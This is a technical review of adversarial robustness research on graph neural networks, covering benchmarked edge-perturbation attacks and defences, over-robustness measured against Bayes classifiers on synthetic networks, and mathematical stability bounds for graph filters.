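In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues examined whether favourable tests had made published attacks look more effective than they were. They carried out 453,461 training runs, including 354,501 to choose the models' settings. The six datasets were four citation networks (Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and arXiv) and two networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel). Linked nodes tend to share a class in Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, a property called homophily, but not in Chameleon and Squirrel, which are called heterophilic.

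For each data split, the researchers tuned the victim (the model under attack) for accuracy on clean validation data. Most experiments used five splits with three runs each. Each run attacked 50 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest margin and ten chosen at random. Most earlier papers copied Nettack's selection, which reserves no places for high-degree nodes.

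On Cora, changing one edge had the following effect.

| Attack | GCN, evasion (% misclassified) | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, evasion | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Naive baseline | 13.2 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 |

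FGA flips the edges with the largest gradients, SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target, and GOttack uses the structural roles of nodes to narrow its search. All six published attacks used a GCN or a simplified GCN as their surrogate. On the GCN, the evasion results had standard deviations of 3.5 to 5.2 points across runs, so most of the gaps between the six attacks are too small to mean much.

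The ranking also depended on the data. On the three homophilic networks, Nettack had the best average rank of the seven attacks against undefended models, at 1.64. On the two heterophilic networks, its average rank was 5.48, the second worst. When limited to changing one edge on Squirrel, Nettack fooled a GCN on 1.9 per cent of targets, compared with 69.9 per cent for PR-BCD.

### High-degree targets and tuned victims

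High-degree nodes were much harder to attack. On the homophilic networks, attacks caused undefended models to misclassify between 5 and 28 per cent of them. On Cora, the three strongest attacks caused misclassification of 88 per cent of nodes with one link, 61 per cent of those with five and 6 per cent of those with fourteen. The decline was uneven and the figures for high degrees were noisy, but the pattern matches the earlier arithmetic of averages.

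Choosing some targets by degree lowered misclassification by 9.8 points on average, and by about 26 points for PR-BCD attacking a GCN on PubMed with three edges. Earlier papers had therefore made attacks look more effective than they are against well-connected nodes. But the new selection isn't representative either. The ten best-connected nodes make up about half a per cent of Cora's test set but a fifth of the targets, so the benchmark's averages do not estimate the risk to a typical node.

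The apparent safety of hubs also depends on the attacker's budget. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes regardless of the target's degree. Mujkanovic and colleagues set budgets in proportion to degree and found that five changes to a node with five links succeeded about as often as one change to a node with one link. Both results fit the earlier example, where the number of edges needed to flip a node rises with its number of neighbours. Needing more changes protects a hub well from someone who can create only a handful of links, but less well from someone with thousands of fake accounts.

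Tuning the victim model also changed misclassification, by between −16.4 and +19.1 points compared with fixed settings, with an average shift of 5.2 points in either direction. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to attack on PubMed. A paper that tests one untuned model may therefore overestimate or underestimate misclassification, and the average shift is about as large as the gap between the best and worst published attacks in the table.

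### An attack that barely searches

The naive baseline, which Ngo and colleagues call L¹D-RND, uses no gradients and no surrogate model. For each change, a random choice determines whether it adds or removes an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and deletes the edge to the one whose surroundings have the largest total feature values. Attacking 50 nodes on Cora with one edge change each took 0.17 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

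The baseline was weak against a GCN, as the table shows. This makes sense because a GCN scales down messages from high-degree nodes. The baseline did better against principal neighbourhood aggregation, where it was the strongest one-edge evasion attack on all three homophilic networks. Principal neighbourhood aggregation also uses the maximum and minimum over neighbours, so it is sensitive to a single unusual neighbour.

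The nearly random attack was also surprisingly strong against defended models. In one comparison on homophilic data, it caused the most errors in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND, it did so in 26 of 30. Ngo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt how much the more elaborate attacks have gained, but it is at least as much a reason to doubt the results for defended models. When a nearly random attack beats optimised ones, the optimised attacks are probably targeting weaknesses that the defended model does not have, and its real weaknesses remain untested.

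### How GNNGuard scored a perfect zero

On Chameleon, every attack on GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly 0 per cent at every budget, because GNNGuard had deleted all of the network's edges. Linked pages in Chameleon are often dissimilar, so a filter that treats dissimilarity as a sign of attack also removes genuine links. The remaining classifier used only each page's own words, so changes to the edges could not affect it.

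The score does not show the resulting loss of accuracy, because the benchmark attacks only nodes that the model already classifies correctly. A model that gets most of the network wrong can still score zero, the best possible score, and a model that gave every page the same label would do so. The area measure used by Mujkanovic and colleagues avoids this problem because a classifier that ignores edges scores zero on it, which is a bad result on that measure.

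The same confusion can make a lower misclassification rate look like a decline. An appendix to the benchmark describes GRAND as deteriorating sharply on heterophilic graphs because its misclassification rate under evasion fell from 19 to 3 per cent, but a lower rate means that fewer attacks succeeded. Without GRAND's clean accuracy, the figure does not show whether the model became more robust or merely stopped using the graph.

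### Two verdicts on GNNGuard

On homophilic data, GNNGuard was the best defence in the benchmark. When attacks changed one edge, it misclassified an average of 5.0 per cent of targets under evasion and 5.9 per cent under poisoning. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues had found that GNNGuard lost much of its reported robustness, and the two defences they singled out for keeping an advantage did not include it.

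Both findings can be true because the attackers differ. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to defeat a particular defence, reasoning that attackers and defenders in practice do not know each other's methods. They estimated what happens when someone uses an existing attack on a system with an unfamiliar defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how much damage an attacker could do with full knowledge of the system, so their figures are the ones to use when claiming that a model is robust.

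The benchmark included a version of PR-BCD that optimises directly against the defended model, and it made only a marginal difference. This is weaker evidence for the defences than it seems, because GNNGuard's cut-off can suppress the gradient for edges that fall below it, leaving a standard gradient attack with no information about many of the changes it might make. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rearrange that step and increase a small stabilising constant from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² during the attack, adjustments that a general-purpose attack does not include.

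Which of the two estimates suits a system's owner depends on how long the defence will stay secret. I would not count on secrecy for a similarity filter, because the idea is published and easy to guess, and an attacker who suspects it can choose similar nodes without knowing the exact threshold.

### Adaptive testing in 2026

Some newer papers do test against informed attackers. In *RGDM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that uses a diffusion model, which generates data from random noise, to create extra labelled nodes and link them into the attacked graph. An existing classifier then trains on the enlarged graph. The main results use standard attacks such as Metattack and Nettack. When Metattack changed 25 per cent of edges, adding RGDM to SG-GSR, a strong existing defence, raised accuracy on Cora from 77.8 to 79.1 per cent.

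Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the generator, its edge filter and the classifier, and let it change the synthetic nodes' links as well. On Cora, accuracy was 74.8 per cent for SG-GSR alone and 77.8 per cent with RGDM. When the attack also followed gradients through the edge filter, the figures were 74.5 and 76.9 per cent.

On all four datasets, RGDM's lead was larger under both adaptive attacks than under the standard one. This is odd, since an attacker who knows a defence should be better able to reduce its lead. Knowing SG-GSR may have helped the attacker more than knowing RGDM did, or the attack may not yet be a strong one against RGDM. The ProGNN experiments show how easily a first attempt at an adaptive attack can stall. Wang and colleagues tried two versions of one attack at one budget, and they say this does not show that RGDM is immune to other adaptive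 attacks.

Even so, their test goes further than the one in *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents another defence from the same year. The GJDNet experiments cover eight datasets and three existing kinds of attack: Min-Max (which targets the whole graph), Nettack and random edge changes. None of these was designed around GJDNet's filter, which ignores neighbours whose similarity to a node is far from the mean or median for its neighbourhood. An attacker who knew that rule could look for harmful neighbours of typical similarity. Adaptive testing is therefore not yet universal, though two papers are too few to show how common it has become.

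## When changing the graph changes the right answer

Researchers who run attack experiments on graphs usually assume that the attack leaves the right answer unchanged, so they count any changed prediction as a mistake. With images, anyone can check this by looking, since a picture of a cat with a few altered pixels still shows a cat. But if an attacker replaces all three links of a paper in a citation network, hardly anyone could tell by looking whether the paper still belongs to its class. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) objected that the right answer may have changed too, in which case a model would be wrong to keep its prediction.

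A budget that looks small can still be large enough to change the right answer. Five per cent of Cora's edges is 263 changes. An attacker can concentrate these on a few papers, and most papers have five links or fewer. Preserving the network's degree distribution, as Nettack does, does not prevent the problem, because swapping the endpoints of two edges leaves every degree the same but can turn links within classes into links between classes.

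Research on images had already separated two kinds of failure. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes classifiers that are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. With images, people can judge which changes are relevant. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) counted an altered image as having changed class if more than 70 per cent of human labellers agreed on a new label.

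Gosch and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a reference classifier, whose prediction they treat as the true class. Their two definitions apply to nodes that the model and the reference classifier initially put in the same class. A change to the graph is an adversarial example if it changes the model's prediction but not the reference classifier's. If it changes the reference classifier's prediction but not the model's, the model is over-robust at that node.

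### A network with a known best classifier

The contextual stochastic block model generates artificial networks one node at a time. It assigns each new node to one of two classes with equal probability, then draws the node's features from a bell curve centred on a different point for each class. It links the node to each existing node with probability *p* if they share a class and *q* if they do not. Gosch and colleagues generated networks of 1,000 nodes with *p* = 0.63 per cent and *q* = 0.15 per cent, which gives an average node 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora. They also varied *K*, the distance between the two feature centres in standard deviations. When *K* is low, a node's features give little information about its class.

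Anyone who knows the recipe can calculate the exact probability of each class for a new node, given its features, its links and the labels of all the other nodes. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no classifier can be right more often. Gosch and colleagues used this classifier as their reference.

With these settings and classes of equal size, each neighbour in class A multiplies the odds that a node belongs to A by about 4.3, and each neighbour in class B divides them by the same amount. Without considering features, the odds are about 18 to 1 in favour of A for a node with three A neighbours and one B neighbour. After an attacker adds three more B neighbours, the odds are 4.3 to 1 in favour of B. Features at the centre of class A multiply the odds in favour of A by only 1.6 when *K* = 1, less than a single A neighbour, but by 90 when *K* = 3, slightly more than three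 A neighbours combined.

### How often common budgets change the class

Gosch and colleagues measured how often the true class changes by linking each target to nodes of the other class and checking whether the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. The table shows the percentage of targets for which it did.

| Edges added | *K* = 0.5 | *K* = 1 | *K* = 2 | *K* = 3 | *K* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
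| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Target's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Target's degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| *Best accuracy from features alone* | *59.0* | *68.4* | *83.4* | *92.6* | *99.3* |

The 100 per cent in the first column follows from counting neighbours. When features carry little information about a node's class, the Bayes classifier predicts the most common class among its neighbours. If all the existing neighbours share the node's class, adding an equal number from another class can at most produce a tie. Nettack's budget allows two more than that, which is always enough to create a new majority.

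The number of changes needed to change a node's class rises roughly in line with its degree, and up to *K* = 3 the average rarely exceeds the degree. Nodes with few links often change class after one or two links are added.

Even so, changes to the right answer do not account for all the success of attacks with very small budgets. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, one edge chosen by PR-BCD fooled a GCN on 32 per cent of Cora targets, about three times the highest rate in the table's first row. The comparison is loose because the targets and networks differ, but it suggests that the right answer had not changed for most of the targets on which the GCN was fooled.

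### Measuring over-robustness

Let R(f) be the number of edge changes that a model's prediction survives, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the test nodes. R(f, g) is the same average, except that the count for each node stops once the reference classifier g changes its answer. Over-robustness is the share of the measured robustness that lies beyond that point:

1 − R(f, g)/R(f).

Suppose a graph has two test nodes and the budget for each is its degree. Node 1 has four neighbours. The model's prediction there survives all four changes, but the true class survives only two. Node 2 has two neighbours. The prediction there survives one change, and the true class survives both. Then R(f) is the average of 4/4 and 1/2, or 0.75, and R(f, g) is the average of 2/4 and 1/2, or 0.5. Over-robustness is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one-third. The model is over-robust at node 1 and vulnerable to an adversarial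 example at node 2, so a model can have both faults at once.

The next table gives results for *K* = 0.5 and a budget equal to each target's degree. The weak attack links a target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. GR-BCD, a greedy attack related to PR-BCD, uses the gradients of the model under attack. APPNP is a GNN that spreads predictions over longer distances.

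| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Over-robustness, weak attack (%) | Nettack (%) | GR-BCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5 | 30.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| GCN + label propagation | 86.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Graph attention network | 77.6 | 29.2 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| Graph attention network + label propagation | 86.7 | 20.5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| APPNP | 76.7 | 30.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| APPNP + label propagation | 86.3 | 22.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
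| Label propagation alone | 89.2 | 13.7 | 5.4 | – |
| Network that ignores edges | 57.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 | – |

Under the weak attack, all six GNNs in the study scored between 29 and 32 per cent, close to the 35.6 per cent scored by a network that ignores edges and so never changes its prediction. The stronger attacks gave much lower scores because they usually changed a model's prediction before the true class changed. The objection therefore weakens claims that a model is robust, especially those based on weak attacks, more than claims that it is fragile.

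A weak attack can even reverse a ranking. When Gosch and colleagues added random links to nodes of the other class, label propagation looked by far the least robust method. When they measured robustness only up to the point where the added links changed a node's correct class, it was the most robust for *K* up to 0.5. With the GR-BCD attack, the ordinary and corrected measures gave similar results.

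Label propagation spreads the known labels along the edges over many rounds, adding the original labels back in each round. In the combined models, the GNN's predictions are the starting values for nodes without labels. The combination reduced over-robustness and often improved robustness to real adversarial examples. It greatly improved accuracy when features were uninformative, but lowered the GCN's accuracy by about one percentage point when *K* was 3 or more.

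Much of this gain probably comes from the labels of a node's neighbours. The Bayes classifier uses these labels, while an ordinary GNN receives only features and edges. The weak attack exploits that difference by choosing neighbours that look like the target's class but carry the other label. A GNN that keeps its prediction under this attack may be making reasonable use of its inputs. Gosch and colleagues similarly conclude that leaving out known labels can seriously limit GNNs.

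### Robustness and accuracy

Researchers on image classifiers have argued that robustness comes at the price of accuracy. Gosch and colleagues proved that it need not when a model classifies one new node added to a fully labelled network. They scored each classifier f by

L(f) + λ[λ₁ L_adv(f, g) + λ₂ L_over(f, g)],

where L is the probability of misclassifying the new node, L_adv is the probability that some change within the budget is an adversarial example, and L_over is the same for over-robust examples. The weights λ, λ₁ and λ₂ can be zero or any positive number. Whatever they are, every classifier that minimises the total is a Bayes classifier, so the robustness terms cost no accuracy.

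The theorem assumes that the reference g is a Bayes classifier, that the available models include one, and that exact ties between classes have probability zero. The proof uses the fact that a Bayes classifier then agrees with the reference, so both of its robustness terms are zero, the lowest possible value. Any classifier that disagrees with it on more than a negligible set of graphs makes more errors and cannot offset them with lower robustness terms.

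The result is nearly true by definition, because the right answer is defined as the Bayes classifier's output. It does not apply to robustness in the usual sense, which can conflict with accuracy. For example, at *K* = 1, a model that kept its prediction after three edges were added would be wrong on about 47 per cent of the altered graphs.

The theorem also does not provide a way to train such a model, and Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs can represent a Bayes classifier. At *K* = 0.5, their GCN was nearly 19 points less accurate than the Bayes classifier. For images, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no existing method improved resistance to one kind of failure without reducing resistance to the other.

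Minimising the robustness terms alone would not work either. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions require a correct prediction to begin with.

### From synthetic networks to real ones

How well the percentages apply to Cora depends heavily on *K*, and nobody knows which value best describes it. If a paper's words nearly determine its topic, the right-hand columns of the first table apply better, and even replacing all the paper's links would seldom change the right answer. The synthetic networks also have only two classes and 21 features, while Cora has seven classes and 1,433 features. Gosch and colleagues repeated the test on a generator that produces a few very well-connected hubs, as many real networks have, and found similar over-robustness. However, each new node there starts with about two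 links, so the test provides little evidence about well-connected targets.

On real citation networks, Gosch and colleagues could only measure how many added links it took to change a prediction. In one test on Cora-ML, the median paper with a single link kept its predicted class after more than ten added links to papers of another class. With few training labels, papers with one link kept their predicted class through more than 40 additions on average, on each of four networks, when the new links went to the class that took the most links to change the prediction. Adding label propagation lowered these numbers and left accuracy about the same. Without a reference classifier, nobody can tell when the right answer changed, so Gosch and colleagues present over-robustness on real data as a conjecture.

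The phrase "true class" is also a problem, because the block model chooses a node's class before drawing its edges. Adding edges later changes the best guess about the class but not the class itself. If someone adds ten false citations to biology papers to a neural networks paper's database entry, the paper is still about neural networks, and a model that keeps its prediction is right. The fraud gangs described earlier add links to make dishonest accounts look honest, and a detector that followed the Bayes classifier might clear those accounts.

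Over-robustness is a fault when the new links are real evidence of a change. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest user's account. The account's new activity should change the prediction. Part of their objection still holds when the links are forged. If the altered graph strongly indicates another class, any classifier that relies on the graph will be misled, so the error is not specific to GNNs.

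### Later attacks and defences

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, used the block model to check whether attacks on a whole graph preserve the true class. Their attack blends the internal representations of nodes in the same class, looks for a blend that misleads the GNN, and searches for edge changes that produce it. The Bayes classifier correctly classified 92.4 per cent of nodes in the clean graph. It classified 90.3 per cent correctly both before and after the AHSG attack, compared with only 77 to 83 per cent for each of five earlier attacks.

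The Bayes classifier lost more points than the GCN against four of those five attacks. Under a version of Metattack, for example, the GCN lost 7.1 points and the Bayes classifier lost 11.4. Much of the apparent success of older attacks in this setting may therefore have come from changing the right answer. Under AHSG, the GCN lost 13.8 points and the Bayes classifier only 2.1, so strong attacks that preserve the class exist. The test used a single synthetic setting with *K* = 0.5, where edges carry most of the information and changes of class are common.

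The group that raised the original objection studied defences in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023). When they attacked Cora-ML with a limit on edge changes across the whole graph but none per node, most of the nodes whose predicted class changed had more altered edges than they had edges originally. On a small social network, a model trained against such attacks learned to ignore the edges almost entirely, much as GNNGuard did on Chameleon by deleting them.

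They therefore limited the changes at each node to half its degree, as well as the total number of changes. On Citeseer, training under these limits raised accuracy under attack from 50.8 to 70.1 per cent for GPRGNN, a model that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. Its accuracy on the clean graph fell only from 74.2 to 73.7 per cent. On Squirrel, clean accuracy fell from 40.0 to 37.8 per cent, which is within the noise. Robustness therefore came with little loss of accuracy here, but the limits also make the test easier. Half of one link rounds down to zero, so the attacker cannot change the links of a paper that has only one.

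The same experiments showed that if the clean test nodes are present during training, a model can also ignore changes to the edges by memorising its answers for those nodes. GPRGNN became almost perfectly robust on Cora this way. The researchers avoided the problem by keeping test nodes out of the training graph.

Limiting how noticeable an attack can be has not solved this problem. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that attackers who target the existing measures can cut their noticeability scores by 64 to 100 per cent while still doing most of the damage. Much recent work still relies on counting changes. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) calls a model robust at a node if no permitted change alters its prediction, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026)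 measures changes to the graph by the number of edges inserted or deleted. Such guarantees can cover graphs on which the original prediction is no longer the best one.

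## Mathematical limits on how far outputs can move

A stability bound is a proved upper limit on how far a model's outputs can move when the graph changes by a given amount. The outputs here are the numbers the network computes for each node, not the labels derived from them. The bound holds for every change of that size, including those no attack has tried. Testing with attacks cannot give this guarantee, because a better attack may succeed where one has failed. The main weakness of these bounds is that many are too high to be useful.

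### Graph filters and their frequencies

Most of the proofs start from a graph filter, which is roughly one layer of a GNN without its nonlinear function. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, represent the graph by a symmetric matrix S with zeros wherever two different nodes share no edge. Multiplying a list of node values x by S passes values between neighbours, and multiplying k times passes them up to k links away. A filter adds up the results with fixed weights:

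H(S)x = h₀x + h₁Sx + h₂S²x + …

Some patterns of node values, called eigenvectors, keep their shape when multiplied by S and change only in size. The factor by which a pattern grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue, λ. Any x is a sum of such patterns, and the filter multiplies each one by

h(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + …

By analogy with sound, engineers call the eigenvalues frequencies and h the frequency response.

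For example, suppose an edge of weight 1 joins two nodes with values 3 and 1. Let S be the Laplacian, a matrix that gives each node the total difference between its own value and its neighbours' values. The pattern (1, 1) has frequency 0 because its two values are equal, and (1, −1) has frequency 2. The values (3, 1) are the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). A filter with h(λ) = 1 − λ/2 keeps the first part and removes the second, so it outputs the average at both nodes, (2, 2). If the edge's weight rises to 1.1, the higher frequency becomes 2.2, where h is −0.1, and the output becomes (1.9, 2.1).

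The function h depends only on the filter's weights. Changing the graph changes the frequencies at which h is evaluated, and usually the patterns as well. A filter is therefore stable if the value of h changes little when the frequencies shift.

### Two limits on steepness

A filter is Lipschitz with constant C if

|h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)| ≤ C|λ₂ − λ₁|

for all pairs of frequencies, so h is never steeper than C. Suppose C = 1 and every edge weight grows by 10 per cent, which raises every frequency by 10 per cent. A frequency of 0.1 moves to 0.11, and the response there changes by at most 0.01. But a frequency of 10 moves to 11, where the response may change by 1, enough to block a pattern that the filter used to pass in full.

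An integral Lipschitz filter has to satisfy

|h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)| ≤ C|λ₂ − λ₁| / (|λ₁ + λ₂|/2).

Dividing by the midpoint makes the limit stricter at high frequencies. In the same example, the response changes by at most 0.095 at both frequencies. The condition also implies |λh′(λ)| ≤ C, where h′ is the slope of h, so the response can be steep near zero but must flatten as λ grows.

### The bound for relative perturbations

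Gama and colleagues measure the change to the graph relative to its existing links. They write the new matrix as

Ŝ = S + ES + SE,

after renumbering the nodes to match the two graphs as closely as possible. If E is 0.05 times the identity matrix, every edge weight grows by 10 per cent. For an integral Lipschitz filter whose response never exceeds 1 in size, they prove that

‖H(S) − H(Ŝ)‖ ≤ 2C(1 + δ√N)ε + terms of order ε².

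| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ‖H(S) − H(Ŝ)‖ | The largest movement in the output for any input of length 1, after the best renumbering |
| C | The filter's integral Lipschitz constant |
| ε | An upper limit on the size of E, meaning the most it can stretch any input of length 1 |
| N | The number of nodes |
| δ | The mismatch between the eigenvectors of E (U) and those of S (V), equal to (‖U − V‖ + 1)² − 1 and never more than 8 |

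When every edge grows by 10 per cent, δ is zero and ε is 0.05, so the main term is 0.1C, close to the 0.095C found above.

The result is much weaker when δ is large. For Cora's 2,708 nodes and δ = 8, the factor 1 + δ√N is about 417, so with C = 1 and ε = 0.01 the main term of the bound is 8.3. But a filter whose response never exceeds 1 cannot lengthen its input, so two outputs for an input of length 1 are at most 2 apart. The bound improves on this limit only when ε is below about 0.0024, and for a larger graph ε must be smaller still.

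The √N arises because the proof splits the input into N patterns, bounds the error in each and adds the bounds as though all the errors pointed the same way. For example, an input of length 1 spread evenly over 100 patterns has 0.1 in each, and these sizes add up to 10, the square root of 100. Real errors may partly cancel, so the formula does not show that larger networks are less stable in practice.

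*Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019), a shorter account of the same bound, notes that a filter's designer can control C but not the factor containing δ and N. *Stabilizing Filters for Graph Signal Generation* (2026) still makes this distinction. Gama and colleagues remove the dependence on N by requiring E to be nearly a multiple of the identity, which leaves 2Cε. This covers edge weights that all grow or shrink by nearly the same proportion, but not the deletion of only one edge, so it has little bearing on the attacks in earlier sections. Gama and colleagues were considering errors in estimating a graph and gradual changes to it, not deliberate attacks.

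Multiplying the filter bound by LF^(L−1) gives a bound for the whole GNN, where L is the number of layers and F is the number of features in each hidden layer. With two layers and 64 features, the GNN's bound is 128 times the filter bound.

### Stability against telling high frequencies apart

A flat response at high frequencies makes a filter stable but prevents it from distinguishing patterns there. With C = 1, the responses at frequencies 0.1 and 0.6 can differ by up to 1.43, so the filter can pass one pattern and block the other. At 10 and 10.5, which are equally far apart, the responses can differ by only 0.05. With the Laplacian, high-frequency patterns are those that differ sharply between neighbours. They matter when linked nodes tend to belong to different classes.

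A nonlinear function can ease this trade-off, which a linear filter cannot avoid. In the two-node example, ReLU turns the high-frequency pattern (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Half of the signal is now at frequency 0, where a stable filter in the next layer can detect it. *Graph Neural Networks* (Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro, 2020) uses this effect to help explain why GNNs outperform linear graph filters. The signal that reaches low frequencies is usually weak and spread out, so a network needs many filters to collect it.

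Ordinary training does not guarantee integral Lipschitz filters, so Gama and colleagues added a penalty for steep responses and tested it on film recommendations. Each node was a film, edges joined films with similar ratings, and the models predicted a user's rating of *Star Wars* on a scale of 1 to 5. The typical error was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.84 without it. When the researchers re-estimated the graph from fewer ratings, the penalised network's outputs moved about a tenth as far as the ordinary GNN's. The added stability did not reduce accuracy here, though this was one task with a one-layer network. The outputs also moved much less than the proved bounds allow.

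### Typical inputs instead of the worst one

The bound above allows for the worst possible input, which may look nothing like real data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate the average movement over a distribution of inputs. Let D = H(S) − H(Ŝ) be the change in the filter, and let K be a table of the average product of the values at each pair of nodes. The average squared movement is then exactly

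Σ K_ij (DᵀD)_ij, summed over all pairs i and j.

Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes whose values have an average square of 1, and the filter replaces each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. An attacker links node u to nodes v and w. The outputs at v and w each change by u's value, and the output at u changes by the sum of v's and w's values. The squared movement, summed over all nodes, averages 4 + 2ρ, where ρ is the average product of the values at v and w, so it averages 5 if ρ = 0.5. A worst-case bound also has to cover inputs whose entire sum of squares, 1,000, falls on these three nodes, for which the squared movement can reach 2,000.

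The formula also shows which changes reinforce each other. Adding edges from u to both v and w has more effect if v and w tend to have similar values. If their values tend to have opposite signs, deleting the edge to one and adding an edge to the other has more effect. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why deleting edges within a class and adding edges between classes is effective.

Gao, Isufi and Ribeiro (2021), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations*, earlier averaged over random link failures instead of inputs. To a first approximation, their bound on the average squared change in the output is proportional to the probability that a link fails. It also grows with the number of nodes and the neural network's depth and width. The bound suits wireless sensors that lose contact at random, but not an attacker who chooses which links to cut.

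Zhang and colleagues use an upper bound to extend their average to several layers, but the proof contains a mistake. Each layer's output moves partly because the graph was altered and partly because the outputs of earlier layers moved. The proof assumes that the square of the sum of these two parts is no larger than the sum of their squares, which is not always true. Two parts of size 1 can add up to 2, whose square is 4, while their squares add up to only 2.

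The bound fails for a small graph of four nodes, all linked to one another and all with value 1, and a network whose two layers each add up the neighbours' values. The output at every node is 9. Deleting two edges that share no node lowers it to 4, so the squared movement summed over the four nodes is 4 × 5² = 100, but the bound is 72. The exact formula for a single filter and the experimental results still hold.

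For those experiments, Zhang and colleagues built an attack, Prob-PGD, that looks for the edge changes that move the outputs most on average, according to the formula. They compared it with Wst-PGD, which targets the worst-case input, and with random changes. All three were evasion attacks, and each changed 1,000 edges on Cora, about 19 per cent of the total, and 5 per cent of the edges in MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules. Each cell in this table gives the movement of the outputs, followed by the accuracy.

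| Network and data | Clean accuracy (%) | Random | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 80.1 | 93; 78.3% | 97; 78.5% | 106; 77.9% |
| GIN, Cora | 74.9 | 974; 71.8% | 16,901; 73.8% | 43,565; 56.7% |
| GCN, MUTAG | 70.0 | 2.2; 73.2% | 2.0; 69.2% | 3.1; 42.9% |
| GIN, MUTAG | 82.9 | 28.6; 70.5% | 37.5; 76.3% | 96.3; 76.6% |

Prob-PGD moved the outputs furthest in all nine combinations of network and dataset that Zhang and colleagues tested, and lowered accuracy the most in eight. But how far the outputs moved was a poor guide to the number of errors. In a simplified graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums over neighbours, Wst-PGD moved the outputs on Cora 17 times as far as random changes did without reducing accuracy any further. On MUTAG, Prob-PGD moved the GIN's outputs more than three times as far, yet accuracy stayed higher than with random changes, although the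 results varied a lot between training runs.

### Does a bound beat the obvious limit?

The earlier calculation for Cora compared a bound with the greatest distance between any two outputs the network can produce. Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026) make this comparison a general test in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*. They call a stability bound informative only if it is lower than a simple upper limit on this distance, because with fixed features and weights, no change to the graph can move the outputs further than that.

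The first bound is for GINs. Suppose every layer adds a node's own vector to the sum of its neighbours' vectors, and no node has more than d neighbours. This step can lengthen the whole set of vectors by a factor of at most q = 1 + d. Ignoring the learned weights, which affect both limits equally, L layers can lengthen the input by a factor of at most q^L. Two outputs can therefore be at most 2q^L times the input's length apart.

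Now let s be the size of the change in the adjacency matrix, meaning the most that the difference between the old and new matrices can lengthen a vector. The change acts at each of the L layers. Its effect at any one layer is at most s, and the other L − 1 layers can each multiply that effect by q. Adding up the layers gives a limit of Lsq^(L−1), which is lower than 2q^L exactly when

s × L < 2(1 + d).

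For Cora, d is 168, so the right-hand side is 338. Deleting a random 10 per cent of the edges gave s = 4.23. With eight layers, the left-hand side is 33.8, so the stability bound is a tenth of the obvious limit. It stays below that limit for up to 79 layers.

MUTAG's molecules have at most three bonds per atom, so the right-hand side is 8. Deleting a random 10 per cent of the edges gave s = 1.27, which makes the left-hand side 2.5 with two layers, 5.1 with four and 10.2 with eight. The condition therefore holds up to six layers and fails from seven, where a limit that ignores the size of the change is tighter than one that uses it.

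The value of s depends on which edges are deleted, not just how many. Deleting k edges that share no nodes gives s = 1 for any k, while deleting k edges at one node gives s = √k. A random tenth of the edges at Cora's largest hub is about 17, and √17 is 4.1, so the hub probably accounts for most of the measured 4.23. Deleting the same number of edges from Cora's densely connected core gave s = 9.20.

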